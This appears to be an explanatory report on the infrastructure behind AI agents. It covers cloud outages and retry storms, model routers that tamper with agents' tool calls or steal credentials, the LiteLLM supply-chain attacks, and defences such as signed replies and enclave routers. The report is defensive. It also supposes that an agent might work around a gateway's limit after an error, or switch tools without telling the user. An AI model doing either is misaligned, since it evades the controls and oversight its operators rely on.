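| 2:25 am to 10:36 am, with some trouble until 1:50 pm | Launches of new virtual servers | Backlogs in the systems that manage servers and their network settings |
| 5:30 am to 2:09 pm | Some load balancers, which share out traffic among servers | Health checks that removed working machines |

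Engineers found the DNS fault within 50 minutes and restored the record by 2:25 am. Most of the outage came after that.

The delay began with the leases that AWS's management software holds on each physical server. The software renews each lease every few minutes through a check that relies on DynamoDB. During the first fault, these checks failed and leases gradually ran out. Customers' programs on those servers kept running, but the software didn't start anything new on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB recovered, the software tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and more attempts joined the queue.

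An example with invented numbers shows why waiting didn't help. Suppose the software can handle 100 leases per second and each attempt expires after 60 seconds. If 3,000 servers need a lease, the last one waits 30 seconds and gets it in time. If 60,000 need one, the queue is ten minutes long. After the first minute, every attempt that reaches the front has already expired, and its replacement goes to the back of the queue, where it will expire too. The software is then working at full capacity without granting any leases. AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am they limited the incoming work and began restarting the management machines, which cleared the queues. All the servers had leases again by 5:28 am.

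This moved the backlog to the next system, which gives each new server its network settings. Some new servers started without a working connection. The load balancers' health checks on these servers alternately failed and passed, and the load balancers removed healthy machines from service. At 9:36 am, engineers switched off the automatic removal, which restored the missing capacity.

Using regions outside Virginia only partly protected customers. Those who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them. But some people couldn't sign in to manage their accounts in other regions, and for a time the database product Redshift rejected one type of login worldwide because it relied on an identity service in Virginia. *The Internet Runs on Names* (Huston and Zhang, 2026) counts 113 dependent AWS services and cites damage estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

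### A crash in Cloudflare's bot filter

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 is a closer parallel to an agent gateway, because the part that failed was a check on traffic. Cloudflare's proxy, the software that receives requests for its customers' websites, gives requests a bot score. A low score means the request probably came from a program, and customers can block visitors with low scores. The scoring model reads a file of "features", the traits it uses to score requests.

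Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers changed a database's permissions at 11:05 UTC. After the change, the query that built the feature file returned many entries more than once, and the file doubled in size. The proxy had set aside memory for at most 200 features, and the new file exceeded the limit. The newer version of the proxy then crashed, and visitors to the sites behind it got an error page. (Cloudflare also says that it normally used about 60 features. Twice 60 is only 120, and it doesn't explain the difference.)

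The fault was hard to recognise because the network kept failing and recovering, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some of the database machines had the new permissions, so bad and good files alternated. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, also went down by coincidence. Staff were not confident of the cause until 13:37, more than two hours after the first errors, when they concentrated on restoring an older file. Most traffic was back by 14:30 and everything by 17:06. Outside measurements by ThousandEyes (2025) support the explanation that requests failed when the bot filter tried to evaluate them.

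Huston and Zhang list ChatGPT, X, Spotify and Discord among the thousands of services affected. Anthropic's assistant Claude also had problems. The requests failed at Cloudflare's proxy, whether or not the models behind it were working.

A website doesn't need a bot score to deliver a page. The bot filter could stop traffic only because it ran inside the proxy that carried the traffic, and the proxy couldn't continue without it. Cloudflare's debugging tools also slowed the network by using so much processing power on the errors. Agent gateways contain many similar parts, such as content scanners and log writers. An operator should know in advance what happens to tool calls when the scanner crashes or the log disk is full.

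The speed of the update also mattered. Careful firms usually release new software to a few machines first, but Cloudflare sends the feature file to its whole network every few minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly. A slower release would leave customers exposed to new attacks for longer, but this file crashed the proxy as soon as it loaded, so even a two-minute trial on a few machines would probably have caught the problem. Cloudflare plans to check the files it generates as strictly as it checks files from users, and to add more switches that turn a feature off everywhere.

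The security company CrowdStrike had made a similar mistake in July 2024. It sent out new threat-detection data that crashed about 8.5 million of its customers' Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start normally, and someone had to repair them one by one. Airlines, hospitals and banks took days to recover. Cloudflare could repair its whole network centrally within hours. Hosted gateways share this advantage over security software on users' machines, although both can fail everywhere at once.

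Many of Cloudflare's customers couldn't respond to the outage because they couldn't log in. The dashboard's login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile was down. The same fault had disabled both the data plane, the systems that carry a service's traffic, and the control plane, the systems that configure and manage it. Customers who wanted to route visitors around Cloudflare therefore couldn't reach the settings. After engineers fixed the file, a backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed the dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30. Facebook had a worse version of this problem in 2021. A configuration change cut off its name servers, which its internal login system also relied on, and the outage lasted about six hours.

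For agents, this overlap also creates an oversight problem. Cloudflare's Access product controls who can log in to a company's internal applications. During the outage, most new logins failed, but people who were already logged in stayed connected. If an agent gateway failed in the same way, agents with an active session could keep working while their supervisors were locked out of the page with the stop button. An operator can avoid this by giving the stop button a separate login and a separate connection to the agents.

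### Dependencies that customers can't see

Cloudflare and Google Cloud failed together on 12 June 2025, even though they are competitors with separate networks. According to Huston and Zhang, Google Cloud's identity service stopped issuing the tokens that let programs use one another, at more than 40 locations at once. A Cloudflare storage service called Workers KV kept its data on Google Cloud, so it went offline too. That disabled Access and Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running AI models, for two and a half hours.

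An identity broker for agents would be in the same position as Google's identity service, because every agent would regularly need new tokens from it. If tokens last an hour and were issued at evenly spread times, half the agents would lose access within 30 minutes of the broker ceasing to issue them, and all of them within an hour. Longer-lasting tokens would keep agents working through a longer outage but would also make revocation slower.

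Suppliers can change such arrangements without telling anyone, so a customer's list of dependencies goes out of date. Huston and Zhang note that nobody has measured the full extent of these hidden connections.

### Fail open or fail closed?

When a check breaks, the system around it can fail open, which means letting traffic through unchecked, or fail closed, which means blocking it all. Different parts of Cloudflare did different things on the same day:

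| Part of Cloudflare | What it did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New proxy | Failed closed | Error pages instead of websites |
| Old proxy | Gave every request a bot score of zero | Sites that blocked bots also blocked people |
| Access | Failed closed for new logins | Most users couldn't log in, but nobody got in unchecked |
| Email filter | Failed open in part | Email arrived, but the filter was worse at detecting spam |

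The old proxy kept running but produced wrong bot scores, and the damage depended on each customer's own rules. Sites that ignored the scores had no trouble, while sites with strict rules turned away real visitors. Similarly, if an agent gateway's risk score broke, a company that blocks every high-risk payment could reject legitimate ones.

A provider that gives wrong answers may be harder to plan for than one that gives none. AWS had designed its customer support site to skip a certain account check if the check didn't respond. During the October outage, the check responded with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. Kashaf and colleagues describe another case, from 2016, in which the certificate authority GlobalSign mistakenly marked valid certificates as revoked. Browsers blocked sites such as Dropbox and the Guardian, though many would have loaded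 the pages if GlobalSign's server had been down. Computers store these answers, which helps during a short outage, but here they had stored the wrong ones, so the problem lasted more than a week.

Whether a gateway should fail open, letting calls through unchecked, or fail closed, blocking them, depends on what it protects. Suppose a gateway checks 10,000 calls an hour, two of them are harmful, and each harmful call would cost the company £500. If the check breaks and the gateway fails open, the expected loss is £1,000 an hour. If it fails closed and each blocked call costs the company 5p in delay, the loss is £500 an hour, so failing closed is better. An unchecked call to a tool that only searches public web pages might do almost no harm, so failing open would be better for that tool. A gateway can apply a different rule to each tool.

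That sum is based on a fixed number of harmful calls, but an attacker who knows that a gateway fails open has a reason to break the check first and then send many more. If the gateway fails closed, anyone who can break the check can stop all the company's agents. For payments and deletions, the risk of a stoppage seems more acceptable, since a company can usually recover from a delay.

People may also override a gateway that fails closed. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for affected firms, such as who had approved emergency routing changes, whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether anyone planned to reverse those changes. A company that routes its website's traffic around Cloudflare has manually made its protection fail open, perhaps without deciding for how long. Employees whose agents stop working could just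 as quickly paste an access key into an agent that doesn't use the gateway.

### What agents change

*Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in Google's book on running large services, describes how one overloaded copy of a service can fail and push its work onto the others until they all fail. Retries can drive this process. In the chapter's example, three layers of software sit above a database, and each layer tries a request up to four times. If the database can't serve requests, one click by a user can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on it.

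Several layers of an agent system can each retry a failed request, and their retries multiply. If the airline's booking tool fails, the gateway might try it four times before reporting an error. The agent might call the tool through the gateway up to four times, and the orchestration platform might run the agent up to four times. That makes 64 calls to the airline for one ticket. If a planning agent also hands the task to four booking agents in turn, the total is 256.

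These retries are nearly harmless in normal conditions, which is why developers add them freely. A request stops as soon as one attempt succeeds, so if each attempt fails independently with probability p, the expected number of attempts is 1 + p + p² + … + p⁶³.

| Chance that an attempt fails | Expected attempts per request |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 100% | 64 |

In a real overload, attempts aren't independent, because each retry makes the next failure more likely. Traffic can then jump suddenly from the level in the table's top row to the level in the bottom row. Letting only one layer retry reduces the maximum to four. Another common remedy is to make each program wait longer after every failure and add a small random delay, so that thousands of programs don't all retry in the same second. Ordinary software reliably follows such a rule once a developer has written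 it, but an agent may treat an error as a problem to solve and look for another way to make the same call, so the gateway should enforce the limit.

A retry can also repeat an action that has already worked. If the airline issues the ticket but the gateway crashes before the confirmation arrives, the agent receives only an error and may buy a second ticket. Payment systems avoid this by attaching a unique label to each purchase so the seller can recognise a repeat. Agents need the same protection when they send emails, make bookings or do anything else they shouldn't do twice.

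Short outages are more likely to interrupt long tasks than single requests. If a gateway goes down 12 times a year for ten minutes each time, it is unavailable for two hours out of 8,760, so a request at a random moment has about a 0.02% chance of failing. An eight-hour task that needs the gateway throughout has about a 1.1% chance of running into an outage, which is nearly 50 times as high. If the agent saves its progress and resumes, it loses a few minutes. Otherwise the task may stay half done, as it can when an operator shuts an agent down. In a similar case in October, AWS's own automation for Redshift tried to replace servers whose credentials had expired, couldn't launch new ones, and left some databases stuck halfway through the change. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 the next morning, almost 14 hours after the main outage ended.

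Agents could also overload the provider they switch to. Suppose three model providers have equal capacity and each runs at 60% of it. If one fails and its customers divide evenly between the other two, those run at 90% and cope. If every router has the same provider as its first alternative, demand on that provider reaches 120% of its capacity, even without counting retries, and it may fail as well. Thousands of agents with the same default settings could switch within seconds, whereas people switch slowly and to different providers. Backup providers therefore need spare capacity.

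Putting all of an agent's tools behind one provider can be a sensible choice for each customer, even though it means that all the customers lose service at the same time. An agent that needs five tools can't finish its task if any one of them is down. If each tool is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five are available together 99.5% of the time, which leaves about 44 hours of disruption a year. If all five are behind one provider that is available 99.9% of the time, and they fail only when it does, the disruption is about nine hours a year. So many of Smithery's MCP servers are on Cloudflare's network that some agents probably already depend on a single provider in this way.

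The evidence for these effects comes mostly from ordinary software. Retry storms made the Dyn attack worse and delayed the recovery of Cloudflare's dashboard, and the outages of 2025 cut people off from ChatGPT and Workers AI. It is still a prediction that agents will multiply retries or rush to the same substitute on a scale that matters. Agent platforms do have outages of their own. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI posted a notice, *Elevated error rates in the Agents API* (2026), which classed the problem as degraded performance and at first gave no cause. Notices like this don't separate new requests from retries, so they can't be used to test the prediction. Operators could help by publishing separate counts of new requests and retries after each outage, along with the number of tasks that stopped halfway and never resumed.

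## What happens when an intermediary is hacked or dishonest?

A hacker or a dishonest operator can copy or change the requests and replies passing through an intermediary while still delivering them. This may go unnoticed because agents keep working, unlike in an outage. A shared intermediary is an attractive target because one break-in can expose the credentials of every organisation that uses it.

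### Two connections with a gap between them

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts most web traffic. If an agent calls a model provider directly, one TLS connection runs the whole way, and nobody in between can read the messages or change them unnoticed. A router splits this into two connections. The first ends at the router, which decrypts the request, chooses a provider and encrypts the request again for the second connection. The reply returns the same way. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that routers work this way by design. An operator can therefore read prompts, replies, tool calls and any passwords in them without breaking any encryption.

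The operator can also change the messages. Suppose the model answers the travel agent with a tool call that pays the airline £640, and someone in control of the router replaces the airline's account number with their own. The agent can't detect the change, because the new call has the right format and the agent never receives the original. The model's safeguards don't help, because the change comes after the model has answered. Coding agents are at greater risk, since their tool calls are often commands that run on a developer's computer. Fu and colleagues note that a router could change a project's files as well as the text the developer reads.

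A request may also pass through several routers. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes a developer who buys access to a model from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller buys from a wholesaler, which sends the requests through OpenRouter to the model's host. The developer chose only the reseller, but all of these firms can read the traffic.

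### What 428 routers did

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) examines how often operators abuse this position. The researchers bought access to 28 routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. According to Crosley's summary of the paper, they ran a coding agent through each router on an isolated computer, executed every tool call that came back and recorded what it did. They also sent Amazon cloud keys and the key to an Ethereum wallet through the routers as "canary" credentials, which they monitored so that any use would reveal a theft.

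| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Hid this until certain conditions were met | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

The study found that nine routers, or about 2%, tampered with tool calls. It also counted 18 cases of credential abuse, none of which involved a paid router. This is weak evidence that paid routers are safer, because if they abused Amazon keys at the same rate as free ones, there would still be about a 30% chance of finding no cases among the 28 paid routers.

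The true numbers may be higher. One router started tampering only after the first 50 requests. Another tampered only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval, and only in projects written in either of two programming languages. Other routers may have tampered only under conditions that the tests never met. An operator who copies a credential without using it also leaves no trace.

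But this isn't an estimate for routers in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free routers used one of two open-source templates. The study also left out the private and enterprise services that large companies are more likely to use. Within this market, sending a request through several routers increases the risk. If 2% of routers tamper with tool calls and a request passes through three unrelated ones, the chance that at least one of them tampers is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%.

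Liu and colleagues also set up poorly secured routers as decoys. Other router operators found them and began sending their customers' traffic through them. The decoys received 440 sessions from people using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, on 398 projects or machines, and these sessions exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for permission. Most of these people probably did not know the decoys existed, since they had chosen only the first router in the chain.

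### A security scanner and two bad releases

Organisations that run their own copy of the open-source router LiteLLM don't have to trust an outside operator, but they still depend on the router's shared code. They often install it from PyPI, the public library of Python software, and in 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions there.

The first attack started with Trivy, a security scanner that the company behind LiteLLM, also called LiteLLM, ran automatically while preparing releases. Attackers had put malicious code into Trivy on 19 March, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the company believes the attackers used credentials stolen in this way to get into its publishing system. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the company's usual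 release process. (Some accounts, including Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, describe the attack as "dependency confusion", which means tricking an installer into fetching the wrong package. The maintainers had better access to the evidence, and Snyk's account agrees with theirs.)

The first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI blocked both malicious versions about 40 minutes later. Their code searched the user's machine for cloud keys, database passwords and keys for logging in to other computers, then sent what it found to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. Anyone who controlled a router could also alter tool calls, but the maintainers describe only theft.

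A mistake by the attackers probably limited the damage. Their code kept starting copies of itself until the computer ran out of memory. A user traced the crash to LiteLLM, and FutureSearch was the first to report the package to PyPI, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that nobody would have noticed the attack without this bug. That may be too strong, but 40 minutes is a poor guide to how long a more careful attack would last.

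The malicious versions reached people who installed or updated LiteLLM without specifying a version. Some had never heard of LiteLLM, because another program had installed it for them. Users of the company's ready-made Docker image, which packages the router with everything it needs, were safe because the image listed exact versions. Customers of the company's hosted service were also safe.

### The same router, seven months later

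The second attack began on 27 May 2026, when LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal agent platform in a public code repository. Staff soon removed the file and noted that they had to revoke the key, but nobody did. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains what happened next.

On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform, an experimental system whose agents proposed changes to code. The agents needed only permission to submit proposals, but the company had given the platform a token from the account that owned its entire code collection. The attacker could therefore change anything in the collection, and used this access to steal tokens from two engineers.

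Normally, a special account on a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve each release. Staff had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. On 21 October the attacker used one stolen token to start a malicious release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang say the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, though this might have attracted more attention.

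The malicious version came out on PyPI and as a Docker image at about 11:40 UTC. Staff learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI froze it at 13:23, but the Docker image stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who could remove it. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such credentials to run AI services at the victim's expense.

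### How many victims?

The published counts measure different things. For October, Martin cites an estimate by the security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. Repeat downloads inflate this figure too, so probably far fewer organisations were affected. None had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

LiteLLM's statement gives no total for March. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an AI-generated summary, gives an August 2026 figure of more than 2,500 organizations exposed. It also says the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines, which are automated processes that build or test software.

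The figure of 434,000 pipelines is hard to reconcile with 40 minutes of availability. If October's 49,000 downloads were spread evenly over the 103 minutes before PyPI froze the package, there were about 480 per minute. At that rate, the March versions would have had about 19,000 downloads, and even five times as many would be less than a quarter of 434,000. The figure isn't impossible, because one saved copy can serve many pipelines, but it may include pipelines that could have installed the package and didn't. The summary doesn't include the counting method. It seems safest to treat the 2,500 organisations as possibly exposed, without assuming that the attackers stole from each one.

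### One credential for 3,000 servers

Smithery's flaw, by contrast, was in a hosted service. In June 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian found that Smithery didn't properly check one setting when it built MCP servers for developers. The researchers could use that setting to read files on the build machine, including one that contained a credential for the cloud company where Smithery ran the servers.

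The credential should have allowed access only to a store of server software, but it also let whoever held it run commands on the servers themselves. The account contained 3,243 applications. Most were MCP servers, and a few were parts of Smithery's own system. To demonstrate the danger, the researchers recorded traffic to one server and found a customer's access key in a request. An attacker could have done the same on the others and collected keys to hundreds of outside services.

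GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential on 14 June and finished the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, though it doesn't say how long the flaw had existed.

### Who can respond?

A flaw in widely used software and a flaw in a hosted service can both affect thousands of organisations at once, but the responses to them are very different.

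| Case | Time until the main fix | Work left for users |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 minutes after release | Remove the software and replace credentials |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 103 minutes on PyPI, 160 minutes for the Docker image | Remove the software and replace credentials |
| Smithery, June 2025 | One day after the report to replace the credential, two days for the full repair | None that GitGuardian reported |
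| Commodity routers, 2026 | No common fix | Leave the router and replace credentials |

By these times, LiteLLM's incidents appear to have ended sooner, but PyPI could stop only new downloads. Neither PyPI nor the company behind LiteLLM could remove the malicious code from machines that already had it. Each organisation had to find out whether it had installed the package, perhaps indirectly, and then replace every credential on the affected machines. Smithery repaired all its customers' servers centrally, but if attackers had copied the customers' keys, it couldn't have cancelled those issued by other companies.

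Hosted services also have an advantage with ordinary security fixes, because the operator can install a fix for everyone before attackers study it. When users run the software themselves, publishing a fix can reveal the flaw before many of them have installed it. LiteLLM (2026) warned that AI agents make this worse by helping attackers quickly turn a published fix into an attack. In October it announced a private registry that would offer early access to fixes for the most severe flaws. This protects those with access, but everyone else waits longer, and any early user could leak the fix.

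Staying on an old version isn't safe either. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it announced a safe new release. Crosley reports that every final release before 9 August had a flaw that let anyone with a login make the router send its model-provider keys to a machine of their choice. Someone who followed the March advice and never upgraded would have avoided the malicious versions but kept this flaw.

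Logs can leak credentials too. LiteLLM (2026) describes a bug, fixed in March, that could write users' access keys into the router's logs in readable form if a company had added its own safety check. Administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read the keys. Logs used to investigate agents therefore need as much protection as the traffic itself.

### Making stolen credentials less useful

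A credential that expires soon is less useful to a thief. If LiteLLM's master key had expired after 90 days, it would have stopped working on 25 August, more than six weeks before the attacker used it. Users' credentials could expire much sooner. If a machine installed the October package from PyPI just before 13:23 and the malware immediately stole a one-hour token, that token would have expired by 14:23. The attacker had begun testing Amazon credentials by about 16:10, so if the tests started near that time, the token would already have been useless.

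An attacker who expects tokens to expire quickly can use them sooner, and malware that stays on the machine can steal each new one. The October version also installed tools for running commands remotely, so replacing credentials before removing the malware could give the attacker the new ones. Short-lived tokens also make agents more dependent on the service that issues them, as the outages at identity services showed.

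Narrow permissions would have helped in both the October attack and the Smithery case. The agent platform needed to propose code changes and the build machine needed to store software, but in each case one credential allowed far more. An operator can list what each credential permits and remove whatever the job doesn't require.

An organisation can also check tool calls after they leave the router. Liu and colleagues tested a filter on the agent's side that blocked downloads from unapproved sites and installations of unapproved packages. It stopped all 1,000 malicious commands and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. But when the researchers designed attacks to get past the filter, every attack succeeded. In the case of the altered airline payment, the company could run its own tool gateway that refuses payments to unknown recipients. This works only if the attacker doesn't also control that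 gateway.

### What a signature proves

Liu and colleagues propose that model providers sign their replies. The signature would cover details such as the model's name, the tool and its arguments, along with a random number the agent sent with its request. The agent would check the signature before acting. If a router had changed the payment's destination, the check would fail, and the random number would prevent anyone from reusing an old reply. Crosley notes that Liu and colleagues found no major provider offering this.

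Signed replies would prevent tampering but not theft, because the router would still decrypt the prompt before passing it to the provider. Signing could also interfere with honest routers, many of which convert replies from one provider's format to another's. Conversion would invalidate the signature, so the agent would need to receive the signed original as well as the converted version.

Signatures can protect software releases in a similar way. After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images so that users could check that an image came from the company. This check can expose a file that an attacker uploads outside the official release system, as long as the attacker hasn't stolen the signing key. But in October the attacker controlled the release system, which built and signed the malicious version, so the signature correctly showed where the software came from but not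 that it was malicious.

In November LiteLLM switched to signing without a permanent stored key, which leaves no long-lived key to steal. But an attacker who controls the release system could presumably still get a valid signature. A separate approval that the release system can't grant itself is a better defence. The device in LiteLLM's office nearly provided this, but the owner's account could switch off the requirement.

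### A router that its operator can't read

The most ambitious defence prevents the operator from reading the traffic at all. Xie and colleagues built a router called AEGIS that handles readable text only inside an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the machine's administrator. The hardware can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of exactly which program is running in the enclave.

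The operator publishes the program's source code and records the program's fingerprint in a public log. A user, or the user's coding agent, can read the code, build the same program and confirm that the fingerprint matches. Before the travel agent sends a prompt, a small program on its own machine requests a fresh signed statement from the enclave. The statement includes the running program's fingerprint and identifies the encrypted connection. The small program checks the statement and doesn't send the prompt if anything is wrong.

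If everything matches, the enclave decrypts the prompt and forwards it unchanged to a provider on a fixed list. The operator's ordinary software still checks the user's login, chooses a provider account and handles billing, for which it receives the amount of text but never the text itself. Someone who broke into this software could interrupt the service but couldn't read the passport number or change the payment.

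In the researchers' tests, tampering and credential theft worked on an ordinary router but failed on AEGIS, including in attacks that activated only on a hidden trigger. For short requests, AEGIS added a median delay of only 5.7 milliseconds, 2 more than the same relay without an enclave. The extra protection also added 12 milliseconds to the start of each session. Agents' prompts can be long, but even for a one-megabyte request, roughly the length of a long book, the total delay was 52 milliseconds. Complete requests through real providers typically took about a second.

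Users still have to trust several things:

- The hardware has to keep the enclave's contents secret and sign only true statements. The prototype runs on Amazon's cloud, and researchers have broken other kinds of enclave before.
- Somebody has to read the code carefully. The central part is only 851 lines long, which makes this realistic. In a small trial with ten planted flaws, Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten, but a real attacker might hide a flaw better.
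- Certificate authorities have to identify model providers correctly. A false certificate could make the enclave send prompts to an impostor.
- The provider has to be honest, because it receives the readable prompt and writes the reply.

The operator can also still see the size and timing of encrypted messages. This matters because models usually send their replies a few words at a time, and Xie and colleagues cite research that reconstructed text from the resulting patterns. A router's operator is unusually well placed to collect this data. Padding the messages to hide their sizes would help, but AEGIS doesn't do this yet.

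Updates are another weak point. A careful user reads and rebuilds each new version of the enclave's program. Others can accept any version the operator has signed, which is less work but exposes them to an attack like the one on LiteLLM in October. The public log would at least preserve evidence of the malicious version.

Sealing a router also makes it much less useful for oversight. An operator who can't read prompts can't strip out passwords, notice a fraud that affects many customers or give investigators a full record. A company could still enforce its own rules by sending its agents' tool calls through a private gateway, but nobody would have the view across customers that helped Anthropic connect thousands of accounts. The operator could instead put the checks inside the enclave, where users could inspect them, but users would then have to trust more code. Counted the same way, AEGIS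 has 1,236 lines of code and the nearest open-source alternative, which does more inside its enclave, has 10,434.

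## Who can watch or exclude people through an intermediary?

An intermediary's operator can read its customers' traffic or refuse to carry it, even if it keeps every hacker out. It may do so for its own reasons or because a government, court or business partner insists. *Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), is the best-known account of how governments use intermediaries to watch or exclude people.

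"Weaponized Interdependence" describes two ways a state can use its control of a hub. Through the "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design in which a few people could observe everyone else, the state can obtain the information passing through the hub. Through the "chokepoint effect", it can cut others off from the hub or punish them for using it.

Both effects require a concentrated network. If banks had ten equally good ways to exchange messages, watching one would reveal little and closing it would cut nobody off. The state also needs legal or physical power over the hub, perhaps because the hub's servers are on its territory, and laws and agencies that let it use that power. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could demand data from its big internet companies but had few legal tools to make them exclude other countries.

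That last judgement may be out of date. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the US imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected.

Other scholars of globalisation, including Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected power to be more evenly spread, because networks have several hubs and states depend on one another. Farrell and Newman reply that important networks tend to become more unequal as they grow. Their two case studies show that their mechanism is plausible, but not how common it is. The more detailed one concerns bank messages.

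### SWIFT, from refusal to exclusion

SWIFT is a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried 6.5 billion messages a year. It doesn't hold the money, but a bank without SWIFT has great difficulty arranging international payments.

In 1992 an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator, and told the authorities to ask the banks. This worked until the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US Treasury began to subpoena its data. SWIFT could not easily resist because it kept a second copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury's programme stayed secret until newspapers revealed it in 2006.

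European critics objected that the US was searching Europeans' payments without European safeguards. At the end of 2009 SWIFT stopped storing messages between European countries in Virginia, which forced the US to negotiate. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and accepted a revised one that July. The revised agreement requires Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request and limits searches to terrorism cases.

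Farrell and Newman conclude that most European governments quietly approved of the surveillance as long as the US shared what it found. A later European Commission review called the programme important and efficient. The review is relevant evidence, but European authorities were receiving leads from the programme, so they weren't disinterested judges. Moving the data gave Europeans some safeguards, but US access continued.

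The same network could also exclude people. In January 2012 a US campaign group accused SWIFT of helping Iran pay for nuclear weapons, terrorism and repression. A Senate committee then backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT, and in March the EU banned SWIFT from serving Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected them and called the step unprecedented. Ending the ban became a central Iranian demand in the nuclear negotiations, so exclusion gave the US and Europe bargaining power.

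Farrell and Newman doubt that either the US or the EU could easily have cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT alone. But in 2018 the US left the nuclear agreement and threatened new penalties, and SWIFT disconnected important Iranian banks even though the EU opposed it. SWIFT said it was protecting the stability of the financial system. A hub may therefore comply with a government that has no direct authority over it if that government can hurt its business.

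After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU made SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks in March to make the war harder to finance. Three more followed in June, including Sberbank, Russia's largest. European leaders had initially spared Sberbank and Gazprombank because they handled payments for the oil and gas that Europe was still buying. Russia had prepared a domestic messaging system after it was threatened with exclusion in 2014. The system was much less useful abroad, but it kept payments inside Russia running. Each exclusion gives other countries a reason to build a substitute, which gradually weakens the chokepoint.

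### Exclusion without a law

Farrell and Newman write about states, but Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term to cover any "actor" that uses its place in a network to gain an advantage. Companies can do this too, sometimes without a legal order.

In December 2010, days after WikiLeaks began publishing secret US diplomatic cables, PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and Bank of America stopped handling donations to it. PayPal and the card networks cited rules against using their services for illegal activity. American politicians had called the leak a danger to lives and urged companies to drop WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks replied that no court had convicted it of anything, and said the blockade cost it 95% of its income. In January 2011 the US Treasury said it had no grounds to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list, but the private companies had already imposed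 much of the effect of sanctions.

In July 2025, the Australian campaign group Collective Shout put pressure on the game stores Steam and itch.io by asking payment companies to stop processing sales for stores that sold games depicting rape, incest and child abuse. It argued that the payment companies were profiting from sexual violence against women and girls. Steam soon removed many adult games and banned content that might break its payment partners' rules. Itch.io hid all its adult works from search, including lawful ones unrelated to the complaint, while it reviewed them. Developers objected that card companies were deciding which legal art people could buy.

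It was hard to find out who had made the decision. Mastercard said that it allowed all lawful purchases and had not required any restrictions on game stores. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had dealt with the payment processors and their banks, which had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage its brand. Both statements can be true, because Mastercard could avoid judging individual games while its rule gave the banks a reason to be cautious and the store a reason to be even more cautious. Developers who lost sales could not appeal to anyone who accepted responsibility.

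Agents would add links to this chain. If an AI travel agent can no longer reach a tool, the cause may be the registry, the gateway, the tool's host or the payment firm that serves any of them. The user may see only an error message, or the agent may choose another tool without telling the user.

### What an agent's log reveals

The agent in the flight example leaves a much fuller record than the payment does. Suppose that an employee books the trip privately, to attend a job interview:

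| | Payment record | Agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A £640 airline ticket | An interview with a competitor on Tuesday |
| Documents | None | CV, passport and calendar |
| Contacts | The airline | The interviewer, and a sister in New York |
| Rejected options | None | A Thursday flight, because of a hospital appointment |

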